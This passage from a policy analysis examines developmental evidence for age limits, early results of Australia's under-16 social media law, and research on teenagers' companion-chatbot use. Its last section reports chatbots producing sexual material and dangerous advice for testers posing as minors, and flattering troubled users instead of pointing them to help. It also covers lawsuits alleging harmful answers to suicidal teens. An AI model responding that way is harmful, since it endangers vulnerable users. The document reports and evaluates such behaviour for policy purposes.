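The results also differed by country. Reasoning developed with age in roughly the same way everywhere except Jordan, but psychosocial maturity showed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya. In the United States it levelled off in the twenties, and in Colombia it peaked in the mid-twenties and then declined. Some of these differences may reflect how people in different places approach the tests. The researchers also tested each person only once, so they compared 15-year-olds with different people aged 25 instead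 of following the same people as they grew up.

### The age depends on the test

Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, objected that Steinberg's team had used narrow, biased tests that captured only part of each ability's development and produced misleading age patterns. Icenogle and colleagues reused some of those tests, so the objection applies to their study too. Repeating digits backwards, for example, is a very different task from judging whether medical advice is sound.

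Results on executive function, the skills people use to plan, hold information in mind and suppress a first impulse, depend heavily on the choice of test. Steinberg and colleagues (2018) used a different mix of measures from the same 11-country project and found that self-regulation levelled off between ages 23 and 26. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined four datasets on people aged 8 to 35 and found fast growth from 10 to 15 and stability by 18 to 20.

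Following the same people as they grow up is better but expensive. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,093 young people at about 10, 14, 17 and, where possible, 21. One task asked them to name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Average accuracy was 85% at 10 and 89% at both 14 and 17. Scores on a planning puzzle, out of 4, kept rising, from 1.89 at 10 to 2.12 at 14, 2.37 at 17 and 2.50 at 21. A legislator could therefore cite the first task to support a minimum age of 14 and the second to support one above 21. The results at 21 are the least reliable, because the pandemic had closed some sites and some participants tested themselves at home.

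The same test may measure somewhat different things at different ages. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* (2025), a study of Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, found three distinct skills (inhibition, switching between tasks, and updating memory) from age 11 to about 15, after which inhibition and switching merged into one. A 16-year-old may therefore combine these skills differently from a 12-year-old, as well as being better at them.

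### The brain at 25

Somerville (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Searching for Signatures of Brain Maturity* and found no support for the popular claim that the brain matures at 25. If maturity means that every measure of the brain's structure, function and connections has stopped changing, she puts the average age somewhere between "the 30s" and "never".

Estimates of when the brain matures differ by a decade or more, depending on the measure. Patterns of connection between brain regions settle at about 22. Some measures of the brain's structure were still changing at 30, the oldest age in a large study, and another study found changes in volume up to age 90. The New York Times (2016) reported that the pruning of connections tapers off by 20 at the back of the brain, while new links are still forming in the frontal lobe at 30. Many studies include no one older than 22, or treat everyone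 over 18 as an adult, so they could not detect a later plateau.

Somerville points to differences between the brains of young adults and older ones. In one experiment, the brain activity of 18- to 21-year-olds facing threats was more like that of 13- to 17-year-olds than that of 22- to 25-year-olds. She proposes thinking of several kinds of maturity, because an adolescent may perform as well as an adult in a quiet room but much worse when rewards, emotions or other people intervene. She gives graduated driver licensing as an example of a law that fits this view.

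Brain scans also add little to behavioural tests as evidence for setting minimum ages. A legislator wants to know what a 16-year-old will do with a car, a drink or a chatbot, and a scan helps to predict that only if researchers have linked such scans to behaviour. Even then, the behaviour is more direct evidence.

### How many people an age misplaces

In Somerville's review, some 8-year-olds had more mature brains than some 25-year-olds by the connection measure. This matters for every age limit, because the averages for different ages can differ even when the people overlap heavily.

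Suppose that a maturity test gives 15-year-olds an average score of 100 and 18-year-olds an average of 104. Scores at each age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10. The share of 15-year-olds who score higher than the typical 18-year-old is:

1 − Φ((104 − 100) / 10) = 1 − Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.345

If maturity follows a bell curve at each age, about 345 of every 1,000 people aged 15 are more mature than the typical 18-year-old, even though 18-year-olds are clearly more mature as a group.

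Suppose a law admits 18-year-olds and bars 15-year-olds. The number of people it misclassifies depends on the score that counts as mature enough, which the law does not specify. The table assumes 1,000 people of each age.

| Score that counts as mature enough | 15-year-olds barred although mature enough | 18-year-olds admitted although not | Total misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 841 | 81 | 922 |
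| 102 | 421 | 421 | 842 |
| 110 | 159 | 726 | 885 |

Any cutoff score would misplace at least 842 of the 2,000 people, or 42%, while tossing a coin for each person would misplace about half. If maturity rises evenly with age, 15- and 16-year-olds would be only 1.3 points apart, and any cutoff score used to separate them would misplace at least 47%.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Folker and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.67 for planning scores at 14, so the gap between 14 and 17 is 0.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 35% of the 14-year-olds scored higher than the average 17-year-old. The overlap is larger for psychosocial maturity. Age accounted for only 9% of the variation in the scores Icenogle and colleagues collected, which implies that about 44% of 15-year-olds would score above the typical 18-year-old.

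Part of this overlap comes from noise in the tests. Someone who slept badly or guessed well gets a score that does not reflect their ability, and this widens both curves. Planning scores at 14 and 17 had a correlation of only 0.26 (1 would mean that everyone kept their place). If noise caused all the changes in rank, the true spread would be about half as wide, and the share would fall from 35% to about 23%. Some of the changes must be real, since teenagers develop at different speeds, so the true figure for planning is probably between 23% and 35%.

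Better tests can track age more closely. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) followed 141 children between 11 and 18 and combined tests of impulse control, risk-taking and emotional processing to predict their age. The predictions were within about ten months of their actual age, with a correlation of 0.71. But a score built to predict age gives more weight to the traits that change most with age, which may not be the ones that keep a person safe. In the same study, boys who were further through puberty than others their age, and so probably looked older, had weaker impulse control and took more risks.

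An age limit can do good even if it misclassifies many people. The drinking age does, though it bars many 20-year-olds who would drink safely. The overlap between age groups mainly affects how much harm the limit does, which grows with the value of what the barred people lose.

### When children recognise persuasion

Some abilities do appear over a short span of childhood, and an age limit fits those better. In 2004, Dale Kunkel and colleagues reviewed research on television advertising for an APA task force. They reported that most children below 4 or 5 cannot consistently tell an advertisement from a programme, and that children below 7 or 8 generally do not understand that advertisements are meant to persuade them. The task force recommended restricting advertising aimed at children of 8 and under.

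An ability that develops over a few years is a stronger basis for an age limit than one that develops gradually. If nearly all 5-year-olds lack an ability that most 9-year-olds have, a limit between those ages puts few people on the wrong side. But this evidence supports a limit far below any that legislators propose for chatbots.

Knowing that advertisers want to sell something doesn't make a child good at resisting them, however, because the child also has to remember that the message is biased and discount it while watching. Television commercials were easier to recognise because they had a beginning, an end and usually an obvious product. A chatbot's brand recommendation in the middle of a sympathetic conversation is much harder to recognise, particularly if the child thinks of the chatbot as a friend. The ages from the television research are therefore more likely to be too low for chatbots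 than too high.

### Ages of sensitivity to social media

British data on social media suggest that vulnerability does not shrink steadily each year, as it would if it simply followed psychosocial maturity. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) used two surveys covering 84,011 people aged 10 to 80. Its main analysis followed 17,409 of them aged 10 to 21, who answered questions every year for up to seven years between 2011 and 2018.

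Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7, and their daily time on social media on a five-step scale from none to seven hours or more. The method compares each person with their own expected level, which removes lasting differences between people, such as a difficult family. In simplified form, the part that predicts life satisfaction is:

wₜ₊₁ = a·wₜ + b·sₜ + e

Here w is how far a person's life satisfaction is above or below their expected level, s is the same for social media use, t is the year, and e is the part the model does not explain. A negative b means unusually heavy use in one year predicts unusually low satisfaction in the next, and unusually light use predicts unusually high satisfaction. Orben and colleagues estimated b separately for each age and sex. An asterisk marks estimates that chance alone would rarely produce.

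| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 11 | −0.11* | −0.05 |
| 12 | −0.14* | 0.02 |
| 13 | −0.08* | −0.05 |
| 14 | −0.04 | −0.10* |
| 15 | 0.01 | −0.18* |
| 16 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 19 | −0.16* | −0.16* |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

The sensitive ages are 11 to 13 for girls, 14 and 15 for boys, and 19 for both. Orben and colleagues suggest that puberty, which girls usually reach earlier, may explain the younger ages, and that leaving home may explain the sensitivity at 19. They had no data to test either idea.

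The effects are small. For a 12-year-old girl, moving one step up the scale of daily use, for example from less than an hour to between one and three hours, predicted a fall of 0.14 points on the seven-point satisfaction scale a year later. This is consistent with *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019), which called such effects "small at best". An average this small could still hide serious harm to a few people.

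The boundaries of these sensitive ages are less certain than the overall pattern. Chance alone would make about one of the 22 estimates statistically significant, but seven are, all of them negative. Statistical comparisons also strongly favoured a model in which the effect varies by age and sex. But the estimate for girls is −0.08 at 13, which is significant, and −0.07 at 16, which is not, so the table is poor evidence that girls are at risk at 13 but not at 16.

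Reading b as cause and effect requires assuming that nothing else that changes over time affects both social media use and satisfaction. That assumption would fail if, for example, a girl's parents separated when she was 12 and this led her both to spend more time online and to become unhappier over the next year. The causal reading also requires that a year is the right interval and that people report their hours accurately, which they often do not. There is some evidence of influence in the other direction, since lower satisfaction predicted slightly heavier use a year later.

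Even if the results are exactly right, they don't support a single age limit. A limit of 16 would cover the early sensitive ages of both sexes, but a limit of 14 would cover only the girls'. Neither would cover 19-year-olds, whose estimate is among the largest in the table. The survey also measured a different activity from talking to a chatbot. It asked about time spent chatting with friends, and until its last two waves it gave Bebo, Facebook and MySpace as examples.

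### Which abilities a chatbot strains

Researchers have not yet measured ages of sensitivity to chatbots in this way. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) offers informed opinion about mechanisms, based on developmental research, consultations with experts and a workshop with AI companies, but does not measure harm. Neugnot-Cerioli concludes that adolescents reason well in neutral situations but are more vulnerable when social feedback, strong emotion or immediate reward is involved. She also warns that evidence about effects is lagging behind use.

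The mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that different uses of a chatbot depend on abilities that mature at different ages. A 16-year-old checking a chemistry answer relies mainly on reasoning, which is close to adult level by then. The same 16-year-old, talking at 1 a.m. after a breakup to a chatbot that agrees with everything, needs impulse control and some resistance to flattery, which develop later. Neugnot-Cerioli points out that one conversation can include both homework and comfort, so the product's label does not determine which abilities the user will need.

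Developmental science can therefore support treating a 13-year-old as more vulnerable than a 16-year-old on average, and treating uses that exploit emotion as riskier for both than uses that answer questions. It cannot set a cut-off, because maturity rises steadily until 30, with no point at which people become mature enough. Someone has to decide how much immaturity is acceptable for a given product, based on how bad the harm is and what the excluded people would lose.

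## Checking whether a limit changes behaviour: 16 for social media in Australia

In 2024 Australia's Parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media, although developmental research could not establish where the limit should be. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and is the closest so far to a test of an age limit on a digital product. The early results mostly concern whether the law reduces access, because researchers can hardly look for reduced harm until children's behaviour changes.

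### What the law requires

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. When the law took effect, a company that failed to do so risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalties, and a parent cannot consent on a child's behalf. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists ten platforms that the regulator considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

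The law restricts accounts but not viewing, so a 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without signing in. Companies choose how to check ages, but eSafety told them before the law began that a birth date typed in by the user was not enough on its own.

### Why 16

In September 2024 a legal review for the South Australian government proposed barring children under 14 from social media and requiring a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. Two months later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national limit of 16, and Parliament passed the bill about a week after the government introduced it.

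The research available at the time was limited. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely correlational, with associations that were often weak and depended on the child, the content and how the child used the platform. After months studying the subject, a parliamentary committee called the balance of benefits and harms a "wicked problem" and did not recommend a minimum age. The British survey data on sensitive ages would support a limit of 17 as well as one of 16.

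In October 2024 more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against the planned ban. They called a ban "too blunt an instrument" and wanted the government to make platforms safer for all children instead. They objected to what teenagers would lose, and said a ban does nothing for children who stay on a platform illicitly or have just turned 16. Supporters argued for the ban as a precaution. Nobody had much evidence about whether a ban would keep children off the platforms, because no country had tried one.

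### What changed in three months

Two research teams surveyed children just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

eSafety recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, with a parent of each, and questioned 1,021 of them again in March and April 2026. Its first report covers the 803 who were still under 16. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, and about three in five used social media at least daily both before and after.

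Account ownership fell more than use because some children kept using the platforms without an account of their own. Of every 100 children surveyed, 37 had an account both times and 13 lost every account they had. Ten of those 13 had still used a restricted platform in the past four weeks. On TikTok, the share of children with accounts fell from 28.2% to 21.7%, but the share using the app fell only from 35.8% to 34.6%.

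eSafety's report has no comparison group, although the regulator also questioned 218 people aged 16 and 17. Children's habits vary with the season, and the first survey ran into the start of the summer holidays. That could easily move reported use by a few points. It is much less likely to explain a ten-point fall in account holding, so the law probably did cause most of that.

Barnes and colleagues used a comparison group in their study. They recruited 436 people aged 12 to 16, of whom 408 answered the second survey. The table shows the shares before and after the law took effect, by age at the second survey.

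| | 12–13 | 14–15 | 16 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a restricted platform in the past week | 95% → 86% | 98% → 89% | 100% → 96% |
| Used a restricted platform every day | 60% → 52% | 77% → 65% | 89% → 85% |
| Used any social media every day | 51% → 49% | 78% → 69% | 80% → 89% |

The main test was a regression discontinuity at the sixteenth birthday, when daily use should jump if the law worked. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The test therefore could not distinguish a law that had no effect from one that ended nearly all daily use among 15-year-olds.

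The study had too few participants close to 16. The researchers had planned for about 450 people spread between 14 and 18, and for a difference as large as 45 points. About a third of those they recruited were 12 or 13, too young to help show what changes at 16, and the calculation for daily use included only 87 people. Even with a larger sample, a change at 16 could have other causes, because Australians can also get a learner's driving permit at that age and, in most states, reach the age of consent. Barnes and colleagues also found that the families of participants just above and just below 16 differed in income and education, which should not happen if the two groups are alike.

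A difference-in-differences calculation on the bottom row of the table looks much more favourable to the law. Daily use of any social media fell among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, a relative fall of about 17 points. But the older group's first answers are inconsistent, since 89% said they used a restricted platform every day and only 80% said they used any social media every day. Some of them probably did not think of YouTube as social media. The same calculation for restricted platforms alone gives a relative fall of 8 points, which could be due to chance in groups this small.

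Time spent fell too, by about 15 minutes a day among 14- and 15-year-olds. Other data suggest small changes. AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey in which 78% of under-16s still had access. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites data showing that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. That is weak evidence about whether social media harms them. Take the largest estimate for 14- and 15-year-olds in the British data, a loss of 0.18 points of life satisfaction for each step up in daily use. A cut of a quarter of an hour would then add about 0.05 points at most on a seven-point scale, and neither survey could detect that.

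Children's views of what was normal did change. The share who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. eSafety suggests that public debate may explain these changes better than account removals, since so many accounts remained.

### How children stayed on

Most children did not have to do anything clever. eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts to explain why, and let them give several reasons:

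- the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%)
- the account listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%)
- the platform's check got their age wrong (18.2%)
- they got round the check another way, such as with make-up or somebody else's ID (12.0%)
- a parent helped them (10.9%)
- they opened a new account after losing one (8.5%)
- they used a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country (7.4%)

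The 50.2% includes any child who gave that reason for at least one account, so it would count a child whom TikTok had checked but YouTube had not. By platform, the figure ranged from 28.2% of Facebook account holders to 48.7% of YouTube account holders. These figures also rely on children's memories, and it is more comfortable to say "they never asked" than to admit lying. Still, more than a third admitted that their account showed a false age.

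Barnes and colleagues found much the same. Of the under-16s who still used restricted platforms, 66% had met an age check. The most common was a question about their age, which 24% of the 12- and 13-year-olds and 39% of the 14- and 15-year-olds reported. Only 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older group had been asked for a selfie. Most got in through their own accounts. Among the youngest, 29% used somebody else's account, and between 15% and 19% of under-16s used a fake one. Only 2% or 3% used a VPN.

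Among parents whose children said they had used social media, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. For children aged 10 to 12, it rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Some children may have become less open at home, or their parents may have assumed that the law was working. Either way, a child who runs into trouble online is less likely to get help from a parent who doesn't know the child is using social media.

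### Where the time went

Both surveys also measured whether use shifted to other products. eSafety found that the share of children who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety had not treated as covered by the law, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although the law covers it.

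Messaging does not seem to have replaced social media, because the fall in one and the rise in the other occurred in different groups. Boys cut their social media use, but their messaging did not rise significantly, while girls messaged more and used social media as much as before. The school term could explain the rise in messaging instead, since children have more to arrange with classmates in March than in the holidays.

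eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Barnes and colleagues asked teenagers whether they now used AI companions more or less. In each age group, between 8% and 12% said more and between 23% and 40% said less. The teenagers were also more likely to report an increase in outdoor play than a decrease. Such answers probably partly reflect what respondents think they ought to be doing.

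These results are mildly reassuring about the risk that closing one product to children will drive them to chatbots. But most children kept their accounts, and only three in a hundred stopped using the restricted platforms, so few had free time to fill with something else. A limit that actually kept 14-year-olds off social media might have a different effect. The surveys also can't show what would happen if a law barred children from companion chatbots but left general-purpose ones open to them. Switching from one kind of chatbot to another would be a much smaller change than switching from social media to a chatbot.

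### Weak limits or weak checks

The Australian experience can be read as evidence that age limits on digital products do not work, because teenagers want to be where their friends are and will find a way in. It could also be that Australia has not really tried an age limit yet, because the platforms have barely applied it.

eSafety takes the second view, and the figures on age checks support it. A company that has not asked a child's age cannot have been outwitted by the child. eSafety is also the body that enforces the law, though, and it suits a regulator preparing for court to find the platforms at fault. Researchers from Stanford University's Social Media Lab and an academic advisory group reviewed its work, which helps. So does the fact that Barnes and colleagues, who had no part in the regulator's evaluation, also give poor implementation as the main explanation. They add that the durability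 of teenagers' habits may be another.

They point to British pornography sites, where access fell by 30% to 50% after age checks came in. This is the best evidence that checks can change behaviour when companies apply them. But VPN subscriptions in Britain surged at the same time, in some cases by more than 1,000%, so some of those visits probably continued through servers in other countries. Pornography sites also differ from social media in that their appeal doesn't depend on whether a visitor's classmates use them.

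The main evidence on the other side is that ten in every 13 children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms, even though the platforms had done what the law requires. The law allows viewing without an account, which is more limited, with no private messages and usually a less personal feed. Even so, stricter account checks may reduce account holding much more than viewing.

Children had little reason to use VPNs or borrowed identity documents while a false birth date was enough. The low figures for both are therefore weak evidence of how children would respond to stricter checks, which could make both more common.

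Better evidence would come from tracking use as checks tighten. If the second reading is right, use should fall on each platform soon after it starts checking properly, and platforms that start at different times could be compared. If use holds steady as checks tighten, the limit itself is the problem. Researchers could also compare children who lost their accounts with similar children who kept theirs, which eSafety plans to do. That comparison could mislead, because a platform is more likely to catch a child who gave a true birth date or who looks young, and such children may have been lighter users all along.

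The two readings may also partly overlap. One parent told eSafety that a 14-year-old came off Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed it, then went back because the others were still there. A limit that removes one account in four leaves most of a child's friends on the platform, so removing every account might do far more than four times as much. In that case, the results so far would be a poor guide to the effect of a limit that companies applied in full, and a government would have to get most of the accounts removed before it saw much benefit.

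### The fight over enforcement

Since March eSafety has been investigating whether Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube comply. Stanciuc reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, told Bloomberg in October that she expected all five to face Federal Court action, but the regulator had not filed a case by 20 October. The government has raised the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and allowed the regulator to demand documents and question current and former staff, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026).

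The companies say they are complying. Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, partly by using AI to look for clues such as birthday parties or school grades. But between eSafety's surveys, the share of children who said they had an Instagram account fell by only 2.3 percentage points, and the share with a Facebook account by 1.2 points. With about two million Australians aged 10 to 15, that would be roughly 70,000 fewer account holders across the two apps. Both figures could be right if many of the removed accounts were duplicates or long abandoned, if children opened new ones, or if Meta removed most of them after April. The number of removed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children have left.

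Meta would prefer a single age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store, so that every app received the same answer. This would deal with the inconsistency between platforms while moving the work and the blame to Apple and Google.

Other cases are under way. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (De Guzman, 2026) reports a class action against Meta. In October, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that challenges to the age rule were due to be heard in November.

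### The comparison with drinking

*Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the Australian government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, after research showed most teenagers were still online. The comparison is partly fair, since the American drinking age saved lives although it cut drinking days by only about a sixth, and Australia could tighten enforcement as Denver's police did. Many people breaking an age limit in its first months is not a good enough reason to dismiss it.

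But the American drinking age was useful even though some people under it still drank, because alcohol is so dangerous that a modest cut in drinking measurably reduces deaths. The measured average effects of social media are small, so a modest cut in use may bring a benefit too small to detect, unless it reaches the few children whom the platforms harm badly. Australia's cut is also smaller so far. Account holding fell by a fifth, but how often children used social media hardly changed, and any harm would come from use. The comparison with drinking is a good reason to keep measuring the effects of the social media limit, but it is not evidence that the limit will work.

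### Results still to come

eSafety will follow its children for two years. It questioned them in June and July 2026, with more questions about online harms, and planned further rounds for November and December of both 2026 and 2027. The evaluation has five aims, covering how far children stick to the limit, what they do online and offline instead, their wellbeing and experience of school, family life, and attitudes in the wider community. It also uses interviews, tracking data from some children's phones and linked government records. The last two could matter most because, like the crash records in the drinking studies, they do not depend on what people care to admit.

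The regulator has published the order in which it expects effects to appear. Platforms remove accounts first, then children spend less time on restricted platforms and come across fewer harms, and their wellbeing improves later. Publishing the order makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks good afterwards. Barnes and colleagues went further by registering their study and publishing their analysis plan before they collected the follow-up data. They planned a second follow-up for December 2026.

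As with COPPA, the law took effect across the whole country on the same day. Researchers will have to use older teenagers, children of the same age in earlier years, or other countries for comparison, and none of these is as good as a state without the law.

The law's independent review may also come too early to show how well the law works. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the law will most help children who are now under 8 and have not started using social media, and they think its full effects may not be visible for a decade. Research described by Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, also suggests that the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. The review is required within two years of the law's start, when the children now under 8 will be 10 at most.

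Other governments are already planning age limits. Britain announced its limit of 16 in June 2026, the month Barnes and colleagues published their results, and plans restrictions that go beyond Australia's. Barnes and colleagues also list proposals in Slovenia, Poland, Spain and Denmark, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye. Slovenia and Poland were considering 15. If neighbouring countries adopted different ages and enforced them equally well, researchers could compare 15 with 16, which they cannot do with Australia's law alone. The European Commission's KIDS Act would prevent that comparison within the Union by setting the same ages everywhere.

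## Assessing the risks of companion use of chatbots

Australian teenagers did not obviously turn to chatbots when platforms began closing their social media accounts, but many were already using chatbots. A legislator who wants a minimum age for chatbots has to show that access does harm, and more harm to younger users. The evidence on companion use ranges from individual deaths to randomised trials, and the strongest evidence comes from adults.

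### How many minors use chatbots for company

The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Robb and Mann told respondents that an AI companion is like a digital friend or character, and that using ChatGPT or Claude in that way also counts. Even so, 46% of the teenagers saw AI companions mainly as tools, and only 33% used them for anything social, such as practising conversation or role-playing.

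Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower and more consistent rates. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but many did so less than once a month. The table converts those answers into shares of all children.

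| Survey | Ages | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |
| | | Social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| | | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| | | As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| | | Romance or flirting | 8% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Casual conversation, ever | 16% |
| | | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
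| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or problems, ever | about 32% |
| | | The same, at least weekly | about 11% |

For concerns about teenagers relying on chatbots for emotional support, the relevant share is closer to one in eight than three in four. Most still turn to people first. Only 5% of the children in the 2026 survey would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else, but the figure was 16% among the least happy children.

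### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of her claims proceed, which meant only that her allegations, if true, could support a case. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with her and in four other cases on undisclosed terms, ABC17 News reports. The court then dismissed her lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

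*More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT guided him in taking his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in another.

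These cases have an advantage over most evidence about dangerous products because chat logs preserve every message, showing exactly how the chatbot responded to a child in distress. A log can prove that a safeguard failed, which is a good reason to require better ones, but it cannot show whether the child would have lived without the chatbot.

A collection of cases also cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a year, and that chatbots have no effect. If 12% of those teenagers had sought emotional support from a chatbot, the same share as among teenagers in general, 180 of them would have had such conversations before they died. The real number would probably be higher, because teenagers in despair are more likely to look for support. But chatbots could be causing 20 of the 1,500 deaths without anyone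 noticing in national statistics, because the total varies by more than that from year to year.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are not broken down by age. They also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, because many people in a population that size would be suicidal anyway. But even a small rate of bad answers would reach many people in danger.

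### Adults posing as teenagers, and simulated children

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to minors in crisis without involving real minors. Robb and Mann report that Common Sense Media's testers found that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika easily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. The group concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It also campaigns for a law to that effect, according to its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), so it is not a neutral tester. Gülen's *Why your lonely teenager should never trust ChatGPT with their mental health* (2025) describes a test by Stanford researchers and Common Sense Media in which general-purpose chatbots often flattered troubled users instead of directing them to help.

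These tests are strong evidence that the products can respond badly, but only weak evidence of how often this happens, because testers steer the conversation towards trouble. The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that a model update in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable answers in deliberately difficult conversations about suicide from 77% to 91%.

A single test conversation may also miss problems that develop slowly. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated users in four age groups and ran each through 30 days of conversation with six language models, for a total of 12,960 simulated days. The simulation updated each user's psychological state as the days passed and scored the safety of the models' responses from 0 to 4, with 4 the safest.

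| Simulated age | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2.91 |
| 7–13 | 3.17 |
| 14–18 | 3.17 |
| 19–29 | 2.64 |

Shen and colleagues found that the models did worst with young adults, but this may be only because the tests for that group were harder. They scored each age group on a different set of six risks. The adolescent set included responses to a crisis, while the young adult set included support for independent decisions. The result therefore may not contradict the assumption that risk falls steadily with age.

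Short tests were most misleading for the adolescent stage. In the adolescent crisis tests, the average score over 30 days matched or beat the first day's score in only 28% of trials. Part of that is unavoidable, because a trial that starts with a perfect 4 cannot improve, but the result is still a good reason to test chatbots over weeks.

The simulation of children measures how the companion models behave, but it provides no evidence about what happens to a child who talks to them. A program can imitate how a 14-year-old writes, but it can't become lonely or stop seeing its friends.

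### Randomised trials in adults

The nearest thing to causal evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a trial of 981 adults by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

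The differences between these groups are good evidence of cause and effect, but they were small and mixed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial's most commonly quoted result is that the participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a required minimum, so the heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start, which could explain the result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

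Two smaller trials come closer to that question:

- **Five weeks.** Researchers asked 89 adults to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependence did not. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the participants a year later and found no reliable differences between the groups.
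- **Three weeks.** Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games turned out to be more habit-forming.

Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a few weeks does not seem to do the average adult much harm. But this finding does not cover the people legislators worry about most, who choose a chatbot themselves and talk to it for hours. The trials are also too small to detect rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a better than one-in-three chance that none of 981 participants would be seriously harmed.

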